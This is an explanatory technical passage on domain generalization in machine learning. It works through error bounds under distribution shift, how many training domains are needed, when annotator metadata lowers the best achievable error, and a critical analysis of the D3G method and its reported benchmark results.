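$$\text{SMA}(h)=\max_f\Big[P_{\text{new}}\big(h(x)\neq f(x)\big)-P_{\text{train}}\big(y\neq f(x)\big)\Big]$$

where f can be any classifier in a chosen class. It is small if h disagrees with each f in the new domain no more often than the true labels disagree with f in the training domain. Calculating it requires labels from the training domain but only inputs from the new one.

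Again let g be the classifier with the lowest total error. In the new domain, h is wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of SMA, they disagree at most as often as g is wrong in the training domain, plus SMA(h). The two errors of g add up to e_joint, so

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\ \le\ e_{\text{joint}}+\text{SMA}(h)$$

Existing algorithms can reduce SMA(h) to roughly a distance between the two sets of inputs, similar to d/2. The training error of h no longer appears in this expression.

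The improvement is easiest to see when there is no shift. If the labels are noisy and the best classifier has an error of 10%, then e_joint is 20%. The older bound on that classifier's error is 30%, while the bound for a predictor with almost no multiaccuracy error is about 20%.

A predictor with a better guarantee is not necessarily more accurate, though. Suppose the class contains both the best classifier and its opposite. A predictor with almost no multiaccuracy error must then disagree with the best classifier about as often as the labels do, 10% of the time. If the noise rate is the same for every input, the predictor's error is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, compared with 10% for the best classifier. Stavropoulos cites a method for turning such predictors into nearly optimal classifiers when there is no shift.

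The new benchmark does little for the two annotator groups. It lowers the limit from 62% to about 52%, because e_joint is still there.

### How many training domains are enough

These bounds concern one training distribution and one new domain. Someone who collects data from many hospitals would rather know how many hospitals are enough for a model to work at most others. Dwork and colleagues answer this by assuming that some model in the class has an acceptable error in every domain, with a small margin.

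Their answer depends on what they call the *domain shattering dimension*. Let τ be the highest acceptable error and α a safety margin. A class of models shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set into two parts, the class contains a model whose error is below τ − α in every domain of the first part and above τ in every domain of the second. The dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

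To shatter two hospitals, for example, a class must contain a model that works in both, one that works only in the first, one that works only in the second, and one that works in neither. A model's good results at the first hospital then don't show whether it will work at the second. If the class can't shatter any pair of hospitals, the dimension is at most 1.

Dwork and colleagues prove a limit for the model that does best in its worst training domain. With n training domains and a domain shattering dimension of G, the share of new domains where this model exceeds the acceptable error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

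$$\text{constant}\times\frac{G\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

They prove that no learner can do much better, but the proof applies to a slightly stricter standard and may require adding a few domains to the original collection.

If G is 5 and the aim is to fail in no more than 5% of new domains, the formula gives on the order of 100 training domains, ignoring the constant and the logarithms. DomainBed's datasets leave between two and five domains for training, which is far too few for this guarantee. Datasets with hundreds of annotators or reviewers are more promising, but there may be no single model that is acceptable for all of them.

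The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Dwork and colleagues prove that the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension times log(1/α), and that for some classes it is that large. Any class that is learnable in a single domain is therefore learnable across domains, as long as one of its models is acceptable in every domain.

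The number of domains needed can be much smaller than the VC dimension suggests. If every model has nearly the same error in all the domains, the domain shattering dimension is at most 1, however flexible the model class is. But this dimension is hard to calculate, so a hospital network could not easily use it to find out how many sites it needs.

The choice of the worst domain rather than the average matters, as a small example from Dwork and colleagues shows:

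| | Error in half of the domains | Error in the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Pooled training picks model B because its average error is lower, even though B is no better than chance in half of the domains and model A is acceptable in all of them. If we knew which half a new domain belonged to, we could use A in the half where B fails and B in the other, for an average error of 15%. Dwork and colleagues assume that no information about a new domain is available, and leave open whether unlabelled data from it would reduce the number of training domains needed.

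Other theories bound the average error over new domains. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2024 bound by Gouk and colleagues for this case. One term in the bound measures how well the models could fit random labels on a set with one example from each domain. More examples from the same domains do not enlarge that set, so only more domains can be expected to reduce this term.

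Wang and colleagues derive a new bound that also depends on the geometry of the feature space. They point out that generalisation to completely arbitrary domains is infeasible, so they require every domain's feature distribution to be close enough to a common reference. Both bounds also assume covariate shift, so they do not cover cases where annotators disagree about the same sentence.

### How much metadata can lower the error

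Posterior drift is the case that Zhu and colleagues set out to analyse. For a new domain D drawn at random, they compare the lowest average error that any classifier could reach with three amounts of information:

$$R_{\text{pool}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid X)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{DI}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid X,M)\big]$$

$$R_{\text{full}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_k P(Y=k\mid X,D)\big]$$

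The first classifier receives only the input X, the second also receives the metadata M, and the third knows the domain's whole distribution. Each picks the most probable label given what it has. The errors can only fall from one line to the next:

$$R_{\text{pool}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{DI}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{full}}$$

Metadata cannot raise the lowest possible error, because a classifier can always ignore them. They provide no benefit when the classifier already has access to the full distribution.

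The two annotator groups make this concrete. Assume now that they are equally common, and that the metadata state which group an annotator belongs to. On the 60% of sentences where the groups agree, the best prediction is wrong 10% of the time with or without metadata. On the disputed 40%, a classifier without metadata faces two equally likely labels and is wrong half the time, while one that knows the group is wrong 10% of the time:

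$$R_{\text{pool}}=0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.5=0.26 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{DI}}=0.10$$

The metadata reduce the lowest possible error by 16 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues' first theorem puts limits on this gain for any distribution. It uses the margin γ(x, m), which is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given the input and the metadata. Writing f_pool and f_DI for the best classifiers without and with metadata, the theorem states:

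$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\}\big]\ \le\ R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \le\ P\big(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{DI}}\big)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. If they agree, the metadata do not change the prediction. If they disagree, using the informed prediction raises the chance of being right by at least the margin and at most 1.

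In the example, f_pool has to choose one label for each disputed sentence, which is the wrong choice for one of the two groups. The classifiers therefore disagree 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time. The margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the gain must lie between 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 and 0.20. The gain is exactly 0.16 here. It equals the lower limit in every task with two labels, because the only alternative to the most likely label is the second most likely one.

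The gain depends on the margin as much as on the disagreement. If each label were only 60% certain, the groups would still differ on 40% of the sentences, but the margin would be 0.2 and the gain only 4 points. So even when annotators disagree often, metadata is valuable only if they are consistent enough for a model to predict what each of them will say.

The second theorem gives a minimum gain under posterior drift. It requires the margin to be at least γ for every input and every value of the metadata. It also requires that, if one draws two values of the metadata independently for the same input, they lead to different best predictions with probability at least ε. Then:

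$$R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

Two randomly chosen annotators belong to different groups half the time, so ε is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The guaranteed gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.20 / 2 = 0.08, which is half the true gain.

The bound is loosest for two labels when the groups are the same size. If only 5% of annotators belonged to the second group, the guaranteed gain would be 1.52 points and the true gain 1.6 points. The gain is smaller than with equal groups because the pooled classifier already suits 95% of annotators, although the gain for the other 5% would be large.

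Real metadata rarely identify a group perfectly. Suppose the classifier receives only the annotator's age bracket, and that 80% of the first group are young and 80% of the second are old. When a young annotator labels a disputed sentence, predicting the first group's label is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| What the classifier receives | Error on agreed sentences | Error on disputed sentences | Overall error |
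|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Sentence and age bracket | 10% | 26% | 16.4% |
| Sentence and group | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Age captures 60% of the gain that full knowledge would bring. A third theorem, parallel to the first, bounds the remaining gap. The best classifier that uses age disagrees with the fully informed one on 8% of all labels, so the gap must lie between 0.8 × 0.08 = 6.4 points and 8 points. The actual gap is 6.4 points. Zhu and colleagues say this theorem addresses a question that Blanchard and colleagues left open in their work on using the distribution of inputs as metadata.

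### When one classifier is best everywhere

If the best prediction for each input is the same in every domain, f_pool and f_DI never disagree, and the first theorem gives a gain of zero. Zhu and colleagues call this shared rule a *universal Bayes classifier*. The label probabilities may still differ between domains, and metadata could then improve the model's probability estimates, but not its accuracy.

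Zhu and colleagues offer this to explain why pooled training is so hard to beat on the standard image datasets, but it can explain only part of the pattern. Pooled training in DomainBed still misclassified 14.5% of PACS images, although people can recognise most of those dogs and guitars in any style. A method that uses only the image could therefore still do much better.

Metadata can still help when the model is too simple to represent the shared rule. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the input is a single number. In the first domain, it lies between 0 and 2, and the label is positive above 1. In the second, it lies between 4 and 6, and the label is positive above 5. Because the ranges do not overlap, one rule can be right in both domains, but it must switch from negative to positive at 1, back to negative somewhere between 2 and 4, and to positive again at 5.

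A linear classifier has only one threshold. If 60% of the data come from the first domain, its best threshold is 1, which misclassifies half of the second domain and gives an overall error of 20%. A linear classifier that also receives the domain can use a threshold of 1 for the first domain and 5 for the second, and make no errors. Body temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit pose the same problem. A reading of 39 indicates a fever but a reading of 98 doesn't, and knowing the unit makes the rule simple.

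The advantage disappears as models become flexible enough to learn the complicated rule from the input alone. Zhu and colleagues prove this for classes of models that grow without limit, and in their tests on PACS, a description of the picture's style helped larger networks less. A gain from metadata in a benchmark may therefore reflect a small model rather than posterior drift.

### From the best classifier to a trained one

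Zhu and colleagues' three theorems all compare classifiers that use the exact values of the relevant probabilities. A trained model has to estimate them, and when it uses metadata, the number of domains often limits its estimates more than the number of examples does. An annotator's age and education are the same for every sentence they label, so 10,000 labels from one annotator cover only one combination of age and education.

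Ten yes-or-no facts about each annotator allow 1,024 different profiles, and 50 training annotators can cover at most 50 of them. With so few annotators, some traits are likely to coincide by chance. If the only training annotator who dislikes sarcasm is also the only one over 60, a model may learn that older people dislike sarcasm. So although metadata never raise the lowest possible error, they can raise the error of a trained model.

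The method of Dwork and colleagues also needs enough labelled examples from each training domain to estimate every candidate model's error there reliably. Estimating these errors to within η takes on the order of (V + log(n/δ))/η² examples per domain, where V is the VC dimension, n is the number of domains and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The requirement rises slightly with n because more estimates have to be accurate at once.

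Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, reaches a different conclusion about pooled training. For a given target error, the number of examples needed per domain has the form

$$\text{examples per domain}\ \ge\ \frac{a}{\text{number of domains}}+b$$

so that additional domains reduce the requirement, but never below b. The proof has a serious flaw. It assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data has a training loss no higher than the average loss of classifiers fitted to each domain separately. The opposite is true, because each separate classifier has the lowest possible loss on its own data. For the two annotator groups, separate classifiers can reach an error of 10%, while a single classifier can't get below 26% with any amount of data.

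Pooled training doesn't need a minimum number of examples per domain either, if the domains are random draws from one population. One example from each of a million domains amounts to a million independent draws from the average domain, so training on them is ordinary supervised learning. A minimum like Zheng's is more plausible for models with a separate part for each domain, since each part has to learn from that domain's examples.

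A further gap arises when the metadata are unlike any in the training data. Suppose all the training annotators come from the first group. R_DI is still 10%, because its definition uses the true label probabilities for both groups. But a model trained on the first group has no evidence that the second group's labels differ. If it applies the first group's rule to everyone, its error is 42% on the second group, even though the metadata correctly identify that group's annotators.

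The same difficulty arises with numerical metadata. If the training annotators are between 20 and 40 years old, the data do not determine how a model should treat a 75-year-old. Zhu and colleagues' theorems do not cover how to extend a pattern from some metadata values to others, so a practical method has to add an assumption. D3G assumes that domains with similar metadata need similar predictions. This is plausible for crops in neighbouring regions with a similar climate, but it can fail at a national border if the two countries label their data differently, as France and Germany do for larch in the tree-species data of Brood and colleagues.

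## Combining domain-specific predictors by domain similarity

D3G, short for "domain distances for domain generalization", trains a small output network for each training domain. To predict for a new domain, it averages their outputs, giving more weight to the training domains whose metadata are most similar to the new domain's. The method first appeared in *Leveraging Domain Relations for Domain Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), and Yao and colleagues published it under a later title at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024.

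Yao and colleagues want specialised predictors because no single model is best for every domain under posterior drift, and because it can be hard to train one network that does well on many domains. But nobody can train a specialist for a domain that has no labels. One alternative is to fine-tune a general model for each new domain, giving extra weight to training examples from similar domains. That requires a training run for every new domain and continued access to all the training data, which privacy rules may forbid. D3G does all its training in advance and then needs only the new domain's metadata.

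### One head per training domain

The network has two parts. A feature extractor e, shared by all domains, turns an input into features. Each training domain d also has its own head h^(d), which turns the features into a prediction:

$$f^{(d)}(x)=h^{(d)}\big(e(x)\big)$$

In one task, Yao and colleagues forecast a US state's temperatures for the next six months from those of the previous six. They train on 24 states, so the network has 24 heads; for their larger protein dataset, it has 92. Because the extractor is shared, a domain with few examples can use features learned mostly from other domains. Similar domains can also share a head.

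The first part of the training loss is the average error of each head on its own domain:

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\Big[\ell\big(f^{(d)}(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This resembles pooled training, except that two domains can give different answers to the same input.

The second part is the consistency loss. It also covers every training example, but it leaves out the head of the example's own domain and predicts the label from all the other heads. The number a_dj, the domain relation, states how similar domains d and j are:

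$$L_{\text{rel}}=\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\left[\ell\left(\frac{\sum_{j\neq d}a_{dj}\,f^{(j)}(x)}{\sum_{j\neq d}a_{dj}},\ y\right)\right]$$

Suppose the heads of two other regions give a barley pixel from one region a 30% and a 10% probability of being barley. If the relations to those regions are 0.8 and 0.2, the combined prediction is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 26%. That is far too low, so the update raises the output of both heads, giving four times as much weight to the head from the more similar region. A head with little data therefore also learns from the examples of similar regions.

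The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{rel}}$$

and Yao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in all their experiments.

The consistency loss imitates test time, when the new domain has no head of its own. Unlike at test time, however, the other heads and the extractor train on the examples being predicted, so a low consistency loss is not evidence that the method will work on an unseen domain.

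The consistency loss also makes related heads more alike, even where they ought to differ. Suppose there are only two training regions, and a certain pattern of measurements is equally common in both but indicates barley 90% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. With the prediction loss alone, the two heads learn 0.9 and 0.3. With λ = 0.5, each head also trains on the other region's examples at half weight, so the first learns (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.70 and the second learns 0.50. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 20, which is useful if the original gap was mostly noise from a small sample but harmful if it was real.

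### Fixed and learned relations

D3G calculates each relation from two sources. One is a fixed relation, which comes directly from the metadata and does not change during training. For the temperature data, it is 1 if two states share a border and 0 otherwise. For a set of satellite images from 18 Asian countries and territories, it is 1 if the two places are in the same part of Asia, such as Central Asia. For proteins, it is a score from STRING, a database of protein interactions. About 91% of the protein pairs have a score of zero, so a new protein has a nonzero fixed relation to only about eight of the 92 training proteins.

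Such relations are crude, and they are the same for every task. Two neighbouring countries may have similar crops and quite different buildings. D3G therefore adds a learned relation. A two-layer network g turns the metadata m_i of domain i into a list of numbers, and the learned relation compares the lists of two domains:

$$a^{\text{learned}}_{ij}=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\cos\big(w_r\odot g(m_i),\ w_r\odot g(m_j)\big)$$

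The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number in the list by the matching number in w_r, which is also learned. Each of the R vectors w_r can therefore emphasise different aspects of a domain.

For example, suppose g gives the lists (1, 1) for one domain and (1, −1) for another, so the domains match on the first aspect and are opposite on the second. With w = (1, 1), the cosine is 0. With w = (1, 0.5), which halves the weight of the second aspect, the lists become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the cosine is 0.6. If R = 2 and these are the two values of w, the learned relation is the average of the two cosines, 0.3.

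The final relation is a mixture of the two:

$$a_{ij}=\beta\,a^{\text{fixed}}_{ij}+(1-\beta)\,a^{\text{learned}}_{ij}$$

Yao and colleagues set β to 0.8 for satellite images and to 0.5 for temperatures and proteins.

A training step then consists of the following:

1. Compute the learned relations between the training domains and mix them with the fixed ones.
2. Run each example through the shared extractor and all the heads.
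3. Compute the prediction loss from the head of the example's own domain, and the consistency loss from the others.
4. Update the extractor, the heads, g and the vectors w_r to reduce the total.

The learned relations are trained only through the consistency loss, because no other loss contains them. If one neighbour's head predicts a domain's labels better than another's, the update strengthens the relation to the better neighbour. But the network g is trained only on pairs of training domains. The Asian satellite data have eight training domains, which make 28 pairs, and g has to learn from these how geographical coordinates affect similarity in general.

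For some new domains, the learned relation alone determines the weights. In one version of the temperature test, the 24 training states are the northern half of the country. Florida borders only Georgia and Alabama, both in the southern half, so its fixed relation to every training state is zero. The value of β then makes no difference, because it scales all the remaining weights equally.

Crasto and Rolf changed the method so that the weights depend on the coordinates of each image rather than those of its domain. Two images from opposite ends of a continent can then get different mixtures of heads. All the test regions also appeared in the training data, so their results concern subpopulation shift rather than new domains.

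### Predicting for a new domain

For a new domain t, D3G computes its relation to each training domain and takes the weighted average of the heads:

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{N}a_{dt}\,f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_{d=1}^{N}a_{dt}}$$

Suppose three heads give a pixel a probability of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 of being barley, and the relations to the new region are 1, 0.5 and 0:

$$\hat y=\frac{1\times0.9+0.5\times0.3+0\times0.1}{1+0.5+0}=\frac{1.05}{1.5}=0.70$$

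A plain average of the three heads would be 0.43. With a threshold of one half, D3G labels the pixel as barley and the plain average does not.

If each head is a single linear layer, averaging the heads' raw outputs is the same as averaging their weights. A developer can then build one head for the new domain from its metadata and use it for every image, with no more computation than an ordinary model needs.

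Dividing by the sum of the relations keeps only their proportions, so a user cannot tell from the prediction when all the training domains are remote. Relations of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 also give exactly 0.70, although the new region then has almost nothing in common with any training region. To detect this, a user would have to look at the relations themselves.

A weighted average with positive weights also cannot fall outside the range of the heads' outputs. For example, the right forecast for a certain input might rise steadily towards the south, with the heads for states at latitudes 47, 44 and 41 predicting 2, 3 and 4 degrees. The trend implies 7 degrees at latitude 32, but no such average of these heads can exceed 4.

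A cosine can be negative, and negative weights could take a prediction outside that range. For example, if two heads predict 0.9 and 0.3 and their relations are 1 and −0.5, the formula gives (0.9 − 0.15) / 0.5 = 1.5, which is not a probability. The formulas alone allow this, but a network g with only non-negative outputs, combined with positive w_r, would prevent it.

### The two hypotheses

Yao and colleagues base D3G on the hypotheses that similar domains have similar predictive functions and that the new domain is similar enough to at least some of the training domains.

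In the synthetic dataset used to test D3G, each domain has a key point on a plane. Positive examples cluster around that point, and negative examples cluster around its reflection through the origin. The best dividing line passes through the origin at right angles to the direction of the key point, so domains with nearly the same direction need nearly the same line. Given the direction as metadata, D3G generalised well to the test domains except for one that had no training domain near it.

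The example also shows how much the choice of metadata matters. Yao and colleagues define the direction as the arctangent of the ratio of the point's two coordinates. A point and its reflection through the origin have the same ratio, but replacing one with the other swaps all the labels. Two such domains would have identical metadata and opposite rules, so the first hypothesis would fail as badly as possible. Recording the full angle would avoid this.

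Real metadata can have the same defect. Two annotators of the same age, education and politics may still disagree about what is offensive. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that poor metadata can lower D3G's performance and that D3G does not have a proven advantage in every situation.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Their main theorem, Theorem 4.1, concerns a simplified version of D3G. It describes each domain by r numbers between 0 and 1, which could be a rescaled latitude and longitude. For a new domain, the simplified method takes all the training domains within a distance B, averages their heads equally, and ignores the rest. If no training domain is that close, it predicts zero. (In this part of the paper the symbol a_ij stands for a distance, so a small value means that two domains are similar.)

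The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The correct heads of two domains differ by at most a constant G times the distance between the domains.
- The domains are spread evenly over the whole range of the metadata.
- Each trained head has a mean squared error of about c = C(H)/n, where n is the number of examples per domain and C(H) measures how flexible the heads are.
- The loss cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the prediction.

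The result is a bound on the excess error, meaning the average loss in the new domain beyond that of the domain's own correct function. Leaving out constants, it is:

$$\text{excess error}\ \lesssim\ B+\sqrt{\frac{c}{N B^{r}}}$$

The first term is bias. Each head in the average belongs to a domain at most B away, so the correct version of that head differs from the one needed by at most GB. The average of the correct versions therefore also differs by at most GB.

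The second term comes from errors in the trained heads. With N domains spread evenly over r dimensions, about NB^r of them lie within distance B. Averaging that many independent errors divides their mean square by NB^r, and taking the square root puts the result back on the scale of the predictions.

A wide neighbourhood thus includes domains that are too different, while a narrow one leaves few heads to average. The best compromise, apart from constants, makes the two terms equal:

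$$B=\sqrt{\frac{c}{NB^{r}}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B^{\,r+2}=\frac cN\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B=\left(\frac cN\right)^{1/(r+2)}$$

The excess error is then of the same order as B. If we keep G in the calculation, c/N becomes c/(G²N), so the neighbourhood should be narrower if the correct function changes quickly with the metadata.

This is the same trade-off as in kernel regression, which estimates a curve at a point by averaging nearby observations, except that here each observation is a trained head.

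The number of metadata dimensions has a large effect:

| Metadata dimensions (r) | Best B when c/N = 0.001 | Increase in domains needed to halve B | Domains needed for B = 0.10 if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8 times | 100 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 16 times | 1,000 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 256 times | 10,000,000 |

With six dimensions, the best neighbourhood covers nearly half the range of each dimension, so domains that count as "similar" can differ considerably. The annotator profiles that Zhu and colleagues use contain 12 facts, which would make the best B 0.61. Adding facts to the metadata can therefore make the guarantee worse, unless the number of domains grows enormously.

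The problem may be easier in practice. If only age affects how people label a sentence, the other 11 facts are irrelevant, and a learned relation g that ignored them would bring the problem back to one dimension. But g would have to learn this from the training domains, whereas the theorem assumes the right distance is known.

### Where the guarantee is weaker than it looks

The benefit of more domains depends on the heads making different mistakes. The proof divides the mean squared error by the number of heads, which is valid only if their errors are uncorrelated. The assumption on c limits the size of each head's error but not the correlation between errors.

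Suppose each head has a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, averaging 36 heads reduces the typical error to 0.017. If the heads instead share a bias of 0.08, that bias accounts for 0.0064 of the 0.01, and only the remaining 0.0036 is independent. Averaging 36 heads then gives a mean squared error of 0.0064 + 0.0036/36 = 0.0065, or a typical error of 0.081. Shared errors are likely in D3G because all the heads use the same extractor and the consistency loss trains each head on its neighbours' examples.

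The proof also omits a term from its final bound. When no training domain is within distance B, the simplified method predicts zero, and the proof bounds the resulting mean squared error by a multiple of 1/(NB^r). The final bound includes only c/(NB^r), which is much smaller when the heads are well trained and c is small.

The case of a single training domain with unlimited labels shows that the term matters. Here c falls to zero, so the theorem implies that the excess error in a new domain also falls to zero. But the predictor has learned only the training domain's rule, and more labels from that domain provide no information about the others.

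A corrected version needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain at least one training domain, which takes a distance of roughly N^(−1/r). Apart from logarithmic factors, the excess error is then bounded by the larger of two quantities:

$$\left(\frac cN\right)^{1/(r+2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N^{-1/r}$$

With 100 training domains and six metadata dimensions, the second is 0.46 however many labels each domain has. The published rate is right once the number of domains exceeds about (1/c)^(r/2). For c = 0.1, this threshold is 10 domains with two metadata dimensions and 1,000 with six.

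The same threshold applies to Yao and colleagues' other claim, that averaging neighbours can beat a domain's own head even in a training domain. A domain's own head has a typical error of √c, and the error bound for the neighbourhood average falls below this when N exceeds (1/c)^(r/2). Their stated condition, (1/c)^r, is stricter than necessary. For c = 0.01 and two dimensions, it requires 10,000 domains when 100 would be enough. The possibility of beating a domain's own head is the most convincing argument for combining heads when each domain has little data, although it too relies on uncorrelated errors.

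The theorem also does not cover weights like those the method uses. The proof gives each domain either full weight or none, but a cosine is rarely exactly zero, so distant domains keep some influence and can together outweigh a close one. Suppose one training domain has a relation of 0.9 to the new domain and 99 others have a relation of 0.2. The close domain then gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 19.8), or about 4%, of the total weight. Adding more distant domains would reduce its share further, whereas in the theorem they do no harm. Fixed relations that are mostly zero, such as those between proteins, limit this problem when β is large.

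The assumption that domains are evenly spread also excludes some realistic tests. Training on northern states and predicting for southern ones, for example, leaves half the map without training domains. A state on the Gulf coast is far from even the nearest training state, and dividing the north into more domains does not reduce that distance.

### When the weights should depend on the input

D3G's weights depend on the domain but not on the input, which can be a problem when a new domain is a mixture of old ones. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, give a minimal example with two possible inputs, a and b, and two training domains, each with a predictor that makes no errors on that domain. The first domain contains only a, always with label 0, and its predictor predicts 0 for every input. The second contains only b, always with label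 1, and its predictor predicts 1 for every input.

Now let the new domain contain a and b in equal parts. If the first predictor has weight α, the combination answers 1 − α to both inputs, and its mean squared error is

$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2+\tfrac12\alpha^2\ \ge\ \tfrac14$$

Even the best choice, α = ½, does no better than always answering one half. Hoffman and colleagues construct a similar case with more domains, in which, for the worst mixture, no fixed weighting does better than guessing at random among the labels.

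The rule behind Mansour and colleagues' result on such mixtures avoids this. In the form given in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012), it weights each predictor by how likely its domain is to produce the input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i}\frac{z_i\,Q_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j\,Q_j(x)}\,f_i(x)$$

Here Q_i(x) is the probability of input x in training domain i, and the numbers z_i are fixed. In the example, only the first domain produces a, so the first predictor gets all the weight for a and the second all the weight for b, which gives zero error.

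Hoffman and colleagues provide an algorithm that chooses the z_i by searching for values that make the loss about the same in every training domain. They also prove that if each predictor has low loss on its own domain, some choice of the z_i gives a slightly smoothed rule low loss on every mixture of the training domains. For classifiers that output probabilities, this can hold even when the label rules differ, but the weights must then use the joint probability of input and label. In practice, the method requires estimating a probability distribution over inputs for each domain, which is difficult for images.

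The two approaches suit different problems. If annotators all label the same sentences, every Q_i(x) is the same, so weights based on the input alone cannot identify which annotator's predictor to use. D3G can identify it if the metadata are informative. In the example with a and b, D3G's consistency loss would probably remove the difficulty, because it trains the first head on b and the second on a. Both heads could then learn the correct answer to both inputs, and the weights would no longer matter, but only because the two domains do not conflict.

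### Equal averaging is a weak comparison

Proposition 4.2 of the D3G paper states that good domain relations give a lower worst-case error than treating all training domains as equally similar. The proof uses a family of domains in which each domain's metadata is a number d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature e(x) has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct prediction is d × e(x).

With many domains, the equal average of the heads is ½ × e(x), because the average value of d is one half. Its mean squared error is therefore

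$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d-\tfrac12)^2\big]\times\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)^2\big]=\tfrac1{12}\approx0.083$$

No amount of extra data reduces this. An average over nearby domains, by contrast, approaches the correct answer as the number of domains grows.

The argument applies when there are many domains. With few, equal averaging can do better by chance. If the only two training domains have d = 0 and d = 1 and the new one has d = 0.45, a neighbourhood of width 0.5 contains only the first domain, so the prediction is zero, while the equal average has nearly the right slope.

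A more serious limitation is that the proposition's baseline, an equal average of heads, ignores the metadata. In this example, the baseline is identical to what pooled training would learn from the inputs alone. The proposition therefore shows that metadata can be useful, but not that separate heads are a good way to use it.

A single model that receives d as an extra input could solve the same problem. If it can multiply d by e(x), it can learn the rule from as few as two training domains and apply it to any value of d, including values outside the training range, whereas D3G would need a training domain close to each new one. But a linear model that only adds a term for d to a term for e(x) would learn ½ × e(x) again, with the same error of 1/12.

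The ordering of errors that Zhu and colleagues prove also applies to D3G. Once D3G is trained, the new domain's metadata determine how it weights its predictors, so its output depends only on the input and the metadata. It therefore cannot be more accurate than the best function of the two, which a sufficiently flexible single model could also represent. Any advantage of D3G must come from its built-in assumption that similar domains need similar predictions, which lets it learn a good function from less data.

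Separate heads can also hurt performance when data are scarce. Zhu and colleagues argue that D3G becomes less robust when there are many training domains and few labels in each. For example, the Amazon dataset in WILDS has 245,502 training reviews by 1,252 reviewers, or about 196 reviews per head. A linear head that turns 700 features into scores for the five possible star ratings has 3,500 weights to learn from those reviews. The consistency loss and shared heads can reduce the problem, but both do so by making the predictors less specific to each domain.

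## What tests of similarity weighting found

D3G outscored every rival in Yao and colleagues' tests, most clearly in protein binding. When other researchers tried it on other data and with other networks, the results were mixed. The tests also make it possible to estimate how much of the gain comes from weighting the heads by similarity and how much from having separate heads.

### The tests in the D3G paper

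In seven tests, Yao and colleagues gave the metadata to every other method as extra input features. Their version of pooled training is therefore a simple form of domain-informed training, in which one model receives the metadata along with the input. If D3G outperforms the other methods here, the reason can't simply be that they lacked the metadata.

| Test | Test domains | Score | Pooled training with metadata | Best rival | D3G |
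|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic task | 5 directions | Accuracy | 44.0 | 66.2 | 77.5 |
| Temperature, north to south | 12 states | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.445 | 0.394 | 0.342 |
| Temperature, east to west | 12 states | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
| FMoW-Asia | 5 countries or territories | Worst-domain accuracy | 26.05 | 26.99 | 28.12 |
| FMoW, official split | Later years, same regions | Worst-region accuracy | 34.87 | 37.64 | 39.47 |
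| Binding, 140 proteins | 29 proteins | ROC-AUC | 74.11 | 75.42 | 78.67 |
| Binding, 121 proteins | 24 proteins | ROC-AUC | 71.91 | 73.57 | 77.24 |

The synthetic task has 15 domains, each with a key point on a plane and 100 examples. Training, validation and testing use five domains each. A dividing line that works in one domain gets almost everything wrong in a domain whose key point lies in the opposite direction, which is how pooled training could score below the 50% expected from guessing. The pooled model received each domain's angle, but it had only five angles to learn from, one per training domain.

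A single network can do much better when it is trained on more domains. In *Continuous Domain Generalization*, Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a comparable task in which each domain is a rotated and rescaled copy of two crescents of points. They trained on 50 domains, and giving an ordinary network the angle and scale as inputs cut its error on new domains from 34.7% to 13.1%. D3G's lead in its synthetic task may therefore be due in large part to having too few training domains.

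The synthetic result could also have been quite different with another random draw of directions, because each test domain accounts for 20 percentage points of the score and D3G failed in the one domain with no close neighbour. Oddly, the paper defines the fixed relation as the difference between two domains' angles, which is largest for the least similar domains. Presumably the software converts this into a similarity.

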